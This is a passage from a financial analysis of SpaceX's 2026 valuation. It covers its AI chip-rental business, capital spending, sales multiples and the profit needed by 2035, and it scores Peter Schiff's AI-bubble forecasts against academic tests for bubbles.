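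Most of SpaceX's costs from renting out chips wouldn't fall if a tenant left, because the chips would keep losing value and SpaceX would still owe interest on the money it borrowed. If its tenants halved their rentals and nobody replaced them, SpaceX would lose about $2.9 billion of revenue a quarter. Even if it saved all the running costs on the unused half, assumed to be 30% of the lost revenue, its quarterly operating profit would fall from $2.8 billion to about $0.8 billion, and if it saved none of them, the profit would disappear.

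If investors became less willing to fund AI developers, SpaceX's tenants Anthropic and Reflection AI would both have less to spend, and rents would fall across the industry. SpaceX would find it harder to borrow at the same time. Google, another tenant, could leave because it is building its own data centres and may need less rented capacity once they are ready. Anthropic's models also compete with Grok, which gives SpaceX a reason to keep some of its capacity for itself.

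Cheap open-weight models need data centres too, so a company that rents out computing capacity doesn't depend on any one developer winning. The rental business would suffer badly only if total demand for computing grew more slowly than supply. The figures for late 2026 show no sign of that yet.

### Paying for the expansion

SpaceX cannot pay for its plans out of its income. In the third quarter it made $8.8 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, and spent $19.6 billion on equipment and buildings. The $10.8 billion difference will probably grow to more than $20 billion in the fourth quarter.

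The company can afford this for a while. It had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, plus securities it could sell. But its fourth-quarter plan will bring capital spending for 2026 to at least $80 billion, above the roughly $70 billion in analysts' forecasts quoted by Gerut. Those forecasts show spending rising to $197 billion in 2028 and debt rising to $350 billion in 2029.

Even those sums may be too low. SpaceX's managers want up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027 but consider 15 more realistic, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). Val Zlatev's figures imply that the large technology companies pay around $50 billion a gigawatt. At that price, filling 15 gigawatts with equipment would cost $750 billion. SpaceX could spread the cost over more years by building the power supply first and adding chips as tenants sign up, but it would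 still have to raise most of the money by borrowing or issuing shares.

### Why critics quoted anything from 40 to 92 times sales

In July, critics of SpaceX quoted price-to-sales multiples (market value divided by a year's revenue) ranging from about 40 to 92. The critics were using revenue from different years. At its closing price of $131 a share on 16 July, SpaceX was worth about 92 times its 2025 revenue. At $121 a share, it was worth 40 times its expected 2026 revenue, which analysts put at about $40 billion.

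Both numbers are valid, but the higher one doesn't account for the fact that the company's sales were about to double, while the lower one includes sales it had not yet made.

The table below recalculates the multiple for 20 July, when the market value was about $1.6 trillion, and for 21 October, the day after the third-quarter results. The October share price of about $157 is an inference. Gerut valued 72 million shares at $10.5 billion on 20 October, or $146 each, and the shares rose about 8% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit as Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026). At $157, SpaceX's 13.58 billion shares would be worth about $2.13 trillion.

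| Revenue used | Revenue known on 20 July | Multiple on 20 July | Revenue known on 21 October | Multiple on 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $18.7 billion | 86 | $18.7 billion | 114 |
| Latest twelve months | $19.3 billion | 83 | $32.0 billion | 67 |
| Latest quarter times four | $18.8 billion | 85 | $58.3 billion | 37 |
| Analysts' forecast for 2026 | $40.2 billion | 40 | $45.9 billion (August forecast) | 46 |

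The share price rose by almost a third between the two dates, but the multiple of annualised revenue fell by more than half. People who still say SpaceX trades at 100 times sales are using revenue from before the rental business began. Thirty-seven times sales is still extremely high for a business that rents out equipment. At that multiple, Nvidia, which keeps more than half its revenue as profit, would be worth about $17 trillion.

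SpaceX told investors in August that it still expected to reach $100 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, which requires about $8.3 billion in a single month. Monthly revenue averaged $4.9 billion in the third quarter, so it has to grow by about 70%. The target is plausible if new data centres open on time, since revenue grew 87% from the second quarter to the third. Reaching it would lower the multiple again, to 21 times annualised revenue at October's market value. But one month at that rate would not guarantee a year of similar sales, especially if tenants can leave at 90 days' notice.

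### What profit in 2035 would justify the price

Multiples of sales can't show whether a price is reasonable, because they leave out profit. Dean Baker's test of the June price, which worked back from the return buyers want to the profit SpaceX needs, avoids that problem. The same kind of calculation for other prices has three steps:

1. Choose the yearly return that buyers want, and let the market value grow at that rate until 2035.
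2. Choose the price-to-earnings ratio at which investors will value SpaceX in 2035.
3. Divide the 2035 market value by that ratio to get the profit SpaceX needs.

For buyers to earn 8% a year, SpaceX's market value would have to double from $1.6 trillion in July to $3.2 trillion nine years later, in mid-2035. If investors then pay 30 times yearly profit, SpaceX would have to earn $107 billion a year. Buyers who want 12% a year, to make up for the risk, need a value of $4.4 trillion. If SpaceX has matured by then and trades at 20 times yearly profit, it would have to earn $222 billion a year.

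The same method turns other valuations into forecasts of profit.

| Valuation | Market value | Profit needed in 2035 (8% return, ratio of 30) | Profit needed in 2035 (12% return, ratio of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitney Tilson's, about $12 a share | $0.16 trillion | $11 billion | $22 billion |
| Morningstar's in early June, about $59 | $0.78 trillion | $52 billion | $108 billion |
| 20 July price, $121 | $1.60 trillion | $107 billion | $222 billion |
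| 21 October price, about $157 | $2.13 trillion | $142 billion | $295 billion |
| Highest close, $201.80 | $2.66 trillion | $177 billion | $369 billion |

These amounts apply if SpaceX pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If its share count grew 2% a year, it would need about 20% more profit to give each shareholder the same return. Such dilution is a concern because SpaceX pays for acquisitions in stock.

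A profit of $107 billion to $222 billion is enormous, but Nvidia earned $65 billion in one quarter of 2026, or $261 billion at an annual rate. To earn that much, SpaceX would have to become one of the most profitable companies in history within nine years, starting from an operating profit of about $11 billion a year. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of $430 billion to $890 billion in 2035. Its sales would have to grow by 25% to 35% every year from the third quarter's annual rate of $58 billion.

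Tilson's view has held up the worst. On the milder assumptions, his $12 a share requires a profit of only $11 billion in 2035, about what SpaceX was already making before interest and tax in the third quarter. He could still be right if the rental business collapses, but the satellite business makes that doubtful even then. Starlink's division alone was earning $9.5 billion a year before tax. At a generous 40 times profit after 21% tax, it would be worth about $300 billion, nearly twice Tilson's figure for the entire company.

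The same calculation is less reassuring for people who bought at higher prices. Starlink would account for about $23 of the $121 share price in July. The other $98 had to come from AI and rockets, and the rocket division lost $0.7 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's *2026 Information Leaflet* (2026). Starlink may also be finding it harder to grow. It added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter, while analysts had expected 2.3 million, and its average monthly revenue per consumer subscriber fell from $83 to $69 in a year as it expanded into poorer countries.

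Morningstar's estimate lies between these positions. It depends on a 2035 profit of $52 billion to $108 billion, so it already assumes great success. It dates from before the rental business began growing quickly, and analysts raised their 2026 revenue forecasts by 14% after the August results alone. They also raised their AI capital spending forecasts by 39%, so the effect on SpaceX's value is unclear.

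SpaceX described a $28 trillion market to investors, though its prospectus cautioned readers not to give such estimates "undue weight". Sales of $890 billion would be only about 3% of that market, which makes the July price look modest. Musk has also said that SpaceX will have revenue of $1 trillion by 2030. If he is right, the shares were very cheap in July. But revenue would have to almost double every year from its third-quarter rate, which will get harder each time because SpaceX needs new data centres for each increase in sales.

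### How investors took the August and October results

SpaceX reported its first results as a public company on 4 August. Revenue was almost 15% above analysts' forecasts, and the loss of $541 million was about a quarter of what they had predicted. The shares had risen 9.4% that day to $125.33 before the report, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They then fell 14%, back to about $108.

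Patra and Kapadia blamed the fall on heavy AI infrastructure spending, which was 47.5% above forecasts. Insiders would also soon be free to sell shares, which may explain part of the fall. Still, investors valued the company less even after seeing its AI revenue more than triple in a quarter. That fits Schiff's argument that AI spending consumes the cash shareholders hoped to receive.

Investors reacted the opposite way in October, although SpaceX again spent more than it took in and announced that it would double its spending in the next quarter. Its shares had risen 4.6% in after-hours trading when Condon (2026) reported on the results in *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*, and more than 8% when Wheatley (2026) did so in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. The analyst Dan Ives told Condon that the results were "just what the Street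 wanted".

| | August results | October results |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue compared with forecasts | 27% higher | 17% higher |
| Net result | Loss of $0.5 billion | Profit of $4.4 billion |
| Capital spending on AI | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion, with a sharp increase planned |
| Shares after the results | −14% | About +8% |

AI revenue beat the forecasts by a smaller percentage in October than in August, so growth alone can't explain the better reception. The profit was probably the main reason, although much of it came from outside SpaceX's operations. Musk also said on the October call that merging SpaceX with Tesla would be a "good idea", and some investors may have bought the shares for that reason.

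The October results are awkward for Schiff. In June he described SpaceX as a company that lost money and traded at 100 times revenue. Four months later it reported an operating profit and traded at 37 times its annualised revenue, and its share price was higher than when he declared the bubble popped. Demand for its data centres appeared faster than most analysts had forecast.

His argument about borrowing has held up better. SpaceX's capital spending exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, and analysts expect it to owe hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. The profits also come from renting to AI developers, and at least one of them, Anthropic, was expecting to return to losses. If Schiff is right that most AI companies will fail, SpaceX could lose its best customers, and one profitable quarter doesn't rule that out.

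## Whether the bubble had popped: prices since July and tests for a bubble

By early December, shares in SpaceX, the company Schiff used as his example, were about 10% above their price on 20 July, when he declared the bubble popped. But AI stocks in general had become much cheaper, with US chip stocks losing another fifth of their value.

### SpaceX's share price after July

SpaceX's lowest close was about $108. The shares ended 31 July at $108.37 and returned to almost the same price after the August results. *SpaceX Stock Near All-Time Low as Investors Gauge Starlink's Funding Power* (De Palmas, 2026) gives a price of $108.15 on the morning of 6 August. The lowest intraday price was $104.83 on 3 August, according to FX Empire. The shares then rose almost 60% by 6 October and lost most of that gain over the next seven weeks.

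The October results lifted SpaceX's shares 7.8% on 21 October, but the shares fell 9.1% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). They ended the month 28 cents below the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026).

SpaceX fell 5% on 20 November after reports that lenders did not want Musk to launch into orbit the chips that secured their loans. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk* (Moadel, 2026) added that bond buyers were demanding a steep premium. Five days later the shares traded at $117.33, according to the German article *SpaceX-Aktie -50%* (2026). They had risen to $127.44 before the market opened on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026).

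The price for 4 December, about $132, is inferred from EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026), which described a price of $134 as 1.51% above the previous close.

| Date (2026) | SpaceX | Compared with 20 July (about $120) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | $108.37 | −10% | Axios |
| 23 September | $148.36 | +24% | EconoTimes |
| 6 October | $171.92 | +43% | EconoTimes |
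| 22 October | $144.75 | +21% | EconoTimes |
| 30 October | $134.72 | +12% | EconoTimes |
| 25 November, during trading | $117.33 | −2% | *SpaceX-Aktie -50%* |
| 27 November, before the opening | $127.44 | +6% | EconoTimes |
| 4 December | About $132 | +10% | Inferred from EconoTimes |

Most of these figures come from one small outlet, but they fit what larger outlets reported. For example, EconoTimes' percentages imply a close of about $148 on 20 October, near the $146 implied by Gerut's report.

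### Other AI stocks

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index is the best available measure of AI stocks as a group, although it leaves out cloud companies and AI developers. It closed at a record 14,634.72 on 22 June (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*), the day SpaceX fell 16%, and had not regained that level by 4 December.

| | High | Around 20 July | Latest | Change from the high | Change since July |
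|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $201.80 (close, 16 June) | Just under $120 | About $132 (4 December) | −35% | +10% |
| Chip index | 14,634.72 (22 June) | About 11,800 (24 July) | 9,362.48 (4 December) | −36% | −21% |
| Nasdaq-100 | 31,361 (October) | n/a | 27,065.43 (30 November) | −14% | n/a |

(The chip index's July level is an estimate from its 67% gain for the year at that point.)

The chip index lost 20.6% in July, then recovered to 12,628.62 by the end of September. It fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. The previous time it fell more than 10% two months in a row was in the autumn of 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

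Large technology companies did better for longer. The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,737 on 4 August, two weeks after Schiff's post, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally*. The Nasdaq-100 reached 31,361 in October, probably its high for the year, since EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) measures its losses from that level. The broader Nasdaq Composite fell below its end-2025 level on 20 November, when The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Moves Red On Year, As Tech Sells Down* (2026) put it at 23,085. It closed at 24,186.78 on 4 December.

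Nvidia's stock fell 25% in November to $152.55, even though the company reported that month that its revenue had doubled in a year. The stock fell another 7.8% on 4 December. Oracle's stock dropped to its lowest price in more than three years that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

Some reasons for the autumn falls are close to Schiff's. Investors doubted that AI could produce enough profit and productivity to pay for the chips and data centres, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips as SpaceX does, fell 12% on the news. OpenAI has promised to pay for far more computing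 than its current sales can cover, though two flat months at one developer don't show that demand for AI has stopped growing.

Other reasons for the falls have nothing to do with Schiff's argument. The chip index fell 12.25% on 5 November, its worst day that month. Investors were wondering whether newly elected officials would restrict the building of data centres, according to an AFP report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) also attributes falls in AI stocks to interest rates and to the regulation expected after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Nvidia had problems specific to the company on 4 December. It was about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, and senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about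 chips that ended up in China.

### Schiff's forecasts, scored

| Forecast | SpaceX | AI stocks as a group |
|---|---|---|
| The bubble has probably popped (20 July) | Borne out on price: it never regained its June high | Borne out for chipmakers, not for the Nasdaq-100 |
| SpaceX's IPO marked the peak (28 July) | Borne out | Borne out for chipmakers to within ten days, not for the Nasdaq-100 |
| A lot more air will come out (28 July) | Not borne out | Borne out for chipmakers |
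| Most of the stocks go to zero as interest rates rise (late May) | Not borne out so far | Not borne out so far |

Schiff's forecast was most accurate about the timing of the peak. SpaceX reached its highest close on its third day of trading, and the chip index peaked three trading days later. The Nasdaq-100's October high is evidence against the forecast, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the index includes companies like Apple that benefited when investors turned away from companies spending heavily on AI.

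SpaceX differs most clearly from the other stocks on the third forecast. It traded at about $115 on 28 July and fell roughly 6% further by the end of the week. It then rose to $172 by early October, and in early December it was still about 15% higher than when Schiff wrote. Chip stocks lost about a fifth over the same period, so anyone using SpaceX as a guide to AI stocks would have got the direction wrong.

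How accurate Schiff looks also depends on the date. In early October, SpaceX was 43% above its 20 July price, and the S&P 500 had set a record since that July date. Schiff would have looked wrong then about almost everything except the chip index, which was still well below its June high. Two months later he looked much better, and that could change again in the next two months.

The forecast that most AI stocks would go to zero has not come close to being true. The chip index was still higher than at the start of the year. Interest rates did rise, as Schiff expected. The 10-year government bond yield rose from 4.7% on 23 July to 5.02% on 4 December, when traders put the chance of a rate increase the following week at 95%. But that rise in the yield takes only about 6% off the present value of a profit due in twenty years. AI stocks plunged on 4 December even though yields fell that day after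 a weak jobs report.

### What selling in November 2025 would have done

Schiff first warned of an AI bubble in November 2025. Prices at the end of that year reasonably approximate what a listener who sold on his warning would have received.

| | End of 2025 | Change to the 2026 high | Change to the latest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip index | 7,083 | +107% | +32% (4 December) |
| Nasdaq-100 | About 25,250 | +24% | +7% (30 November) |
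| Nasdaq Composite | About 23,240 | n/a | +4% (4 December) |
| Nvidia | $186.50 | n/a | −18% (30 November) |

Someone who sold chip stocks in general missed a doubling, and would still have been almost a third better off holding them. Someone who sold the Nasdaq Composite and put the money in a savings account at about 4% did about as well as someone who held. Selling Nvidia or Oracle avoided a loss. Oracle had already fallen 41% between January and late July, by Schiff's figures, and was lower still in December.

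SpaceX was not yet listed, so the warning could not have helped anyone avoid the stock. Schiff's June remark that this was "the peak of the bubble" was more useful, because a listener who then did not buy SpaceX at $201.80 avoided a loss of 35%.

### Fama's test: a bubble has to be predictable

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist, shared the 2013 Nobel Prize for research on how share prices reflect information. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, he described a bubble as "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He found no reliable evidence that anyone could predict such declines. Whenever a crash happens, some forecasters will have warned of it shortly before, and people remember them and forget the others.

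Fama's example was the economist Robert Shiller, who warned in December 1996 that US shares were too expensive. An index of US shares that includes dividends stood at 1,518 at the time. It more than doubled to 3,191 by September 2000, then fell to a low of 1,739 in March 2003, which was still about 15% higher than when Shiller gave the warning.

Schiff's November 2025 warning looks much the same so far. The chip index rose from 7,083 to 14,635, then fell to 9,362. By Fama's standard the warning failed, because a person who acted on it did worse than one who ignored it.

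Fama's comparison is a little unfair to Shiller, though. Short-term government debt would have returned almost 30% between the end of 1996 and early 2003, more than shares did. Fama's test is a good way to judge forecasters, but a price can be too high long before it falls, so a forecaster's bad timing doesn't show that the price was right.

Schiff's June and July calls were right about chip stocks. One success would not satisfy Fama, who would ask for a rule, written down in advance, that works repeatedly. Schiff has no such rule, and he has predicted many crashes that never came.

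### How often industries crash after a steep rise

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for such a rule in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). In US industry returns from 1926 to 2014, they found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years, and 21 of the 40 cases ended in one.

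The chance of a crash increased with the size of the rise.

| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50 points | About 20% |
| 100 points | About 53% |
| 150 points | About 80% |

Fama was still right about average returns, which were not unusually low after these steep rises. Suppose ten industries have doubled, and then five fall 40% and five rise another 60%. An investor who held equal amounts of all ten after they doubled gains 10%, an ordinary return, even though half the industries crashed. Selling all ten would have avoided the crashes but also missed the gains.

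Even when a crash came, it was usually late. After first meeting the study's conditions, shares kept rising for about half a year on average and gained around 30%. An investor who bet against them immediately would have had to withstand a loss of about that size before the crash.

The chip index easily meets the conditions. It was at roughly 5,500 in June 2024, so it rose about 165% in the two years to its record. The S&P 500 rose at most 42% over the same period, a difference of more than 120 percentage points. The study's figures would therefore put the chance of a crash between a half and two thirds. The lower end is the safer estimate, because the difference is measured at the peak, and nobody knew in June that it was the peak.

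A 40% fall from the record would take the index to about 8,780. It closed about 7% above that level on 4 December, after falling 6.4% that day. It had also dropped 10.7% on 20 November and 7.9% on 24 November, so it may have come very close to that level or briefly fallen below it. At its closes at the end of November and on 4 December, the index had not yet crashed by the study's definition.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that some rises were more dangerous than others. Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when companies had issued a lot of new shares and when young companies had risen more than old ones. All four warning signs were present in June 2026:

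- The chip index moved by 5% or more on 17 days in less than seven months.
- Most of its two-year gain came in the last six months.
- SpaceX and Alphabet each sold about $85 billion of shares in June.
- SpaceX rose almost 50% above its IPO price in three trading days.

These signs make a crash more likely than the size of the rise alone suggests, but the study can't show how much more likely in a single case. Its forty episodes also amount to fewer than forty independent tests, because several belong to the same booms, such as the one in technology shares in the late 1990s.

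The study provides little evidence about SpaceX on its own, because it covers whole industries and SpaceX had no two-year price history. Single companies fall 40% far more often than industries do, since one failed product or lost customer can cause such a drop.

### A rise and fall without irrational investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, explains how shares in a new technology can soar and then collapse even if every investor is rational.

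In their model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology is, and only a few companies use it. Its failure would hurt those companies but barely affect the rest of the economy, so investors who own many different shares don't demand a high return for taking that risk. Good news then raises expected profits and share prices.

If the news is good enough, the whole economy starts to adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt almost every company at once, along with people's jobs and incomes, so investors can no longer protect themselves by owning other shares. They demand a higher return for the risk, and the price has to fall to provide it.

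An invented example shows how large the effect can be. If a company's profit grows 3% a year forever, the company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors want and 3%.

| Stage | Expected profit next year | Return investors want | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies use the technology | $5 | 7% | $125 |
| Good news arrives | $8 | 7% | $200 |
| The whole economy adopts it | $8 | 9% | $133 |

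The share rises 60% and then loses a third of its value, although the profit forecast never got worse. The chart resembles a bubble in hindsight, but investors had no reason to expect the fall when the share was at $200, because they didn't know whether the technology would spread. The pattern seems common only because historians study the technologies that did spread.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with US railway shares from 1830 to 1861 and technology shares from 1992 to 2005. Both groups rose and fell roughly as the model predicts, and their prices became more volatile and more sensitive to the wider market as the technology spread. These patterns are consistent with their explanation but don't rule out irrational buying, which would also make shares volatile.

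The model fits the AI boom only partly. AI has become important enough to the economy for investors to see it as a risk they can't avoid. But if that were the main reason for the falls, other shares should have fallen too. On 4 December more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell, though the index lost about 1.5%, and four in five rose on the day of Alphabet's big fall in October. Investors were selling AI stocks and keeping the rest, which looks more like doubt about AI companies' profits than fear for the whole economy.

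SpaceX's share price is even harder to explain this way. If buyers at $201.80 expected to earn 8% a year until mid-2035, and nobody has since changed their estimate of what the shares will be worth then, each later price implies the annual return that buyers at that price wanted.

| Date (2026) | Price | Yearly return buyers must have wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | $201.80 | 8% |
| 31 July | $108.37 | 16% |
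| 6 October | $171.92 | 10% |
| 4 December | About $132 | 14% |

SpaceX's risk to the economy did not double in six weeks and then fall back by October. Some of the later movement in its share price reflects real news, such as the rental income SpaceX reported in August and October. There was much less such news between mid-June and the end of July, so the model can't account for most of the first fall in the price.

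### Why neither a fall nor a recovery settles it

A 46% fall has at least three possible explanations. The first price may have been far too high, as Schiff says. Investors may have begun to demand a higher return, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model. Or bad news may have made a reasonable price out of date. The price chart looks the same in each case, so only evidence about the company's income can tell them apart. Facebook's fall of almost half in 2012 turned out to be a very poor guide to what the company was worth.

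That evidence is different for SpaceX and Nvidia. SpaceX was losing money at its highest close, a price that required a profit of at least $177 billion in 2035. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so at $152.55 it was worth about $3.7 trillion, or 14 times its annual profit at the latest quarterly rate. SpaceX's June price therefore fits the first half of the definition of a bubble much better than Nvidia's late November price. But if Jim Chanos is right that suppliers' profits are temporarily high, Nvidia could prove expensive even at 14 times profit.

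A recovery also does not prove that the earlier price was reasonable. Cisco's shares closed at about $80 in March 2000 and did not pass that price again until December 2025, even though the company sold the equipment that the internet runs on and made large profits for most of that time. To earn 8% a year before dividends, a buyer in March 2000 would have needed the shares to reach almost $580 by December 2025.

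Investors who paid $201.80 for SpaceX shares in June also need the price to reach about $275 by mid-2030, or about $403 by mid-2035, to earn 8% a year. If the price only returned to $201.80 in 2030, it would have fully recovered, but those investors would have earned nothing in four years.
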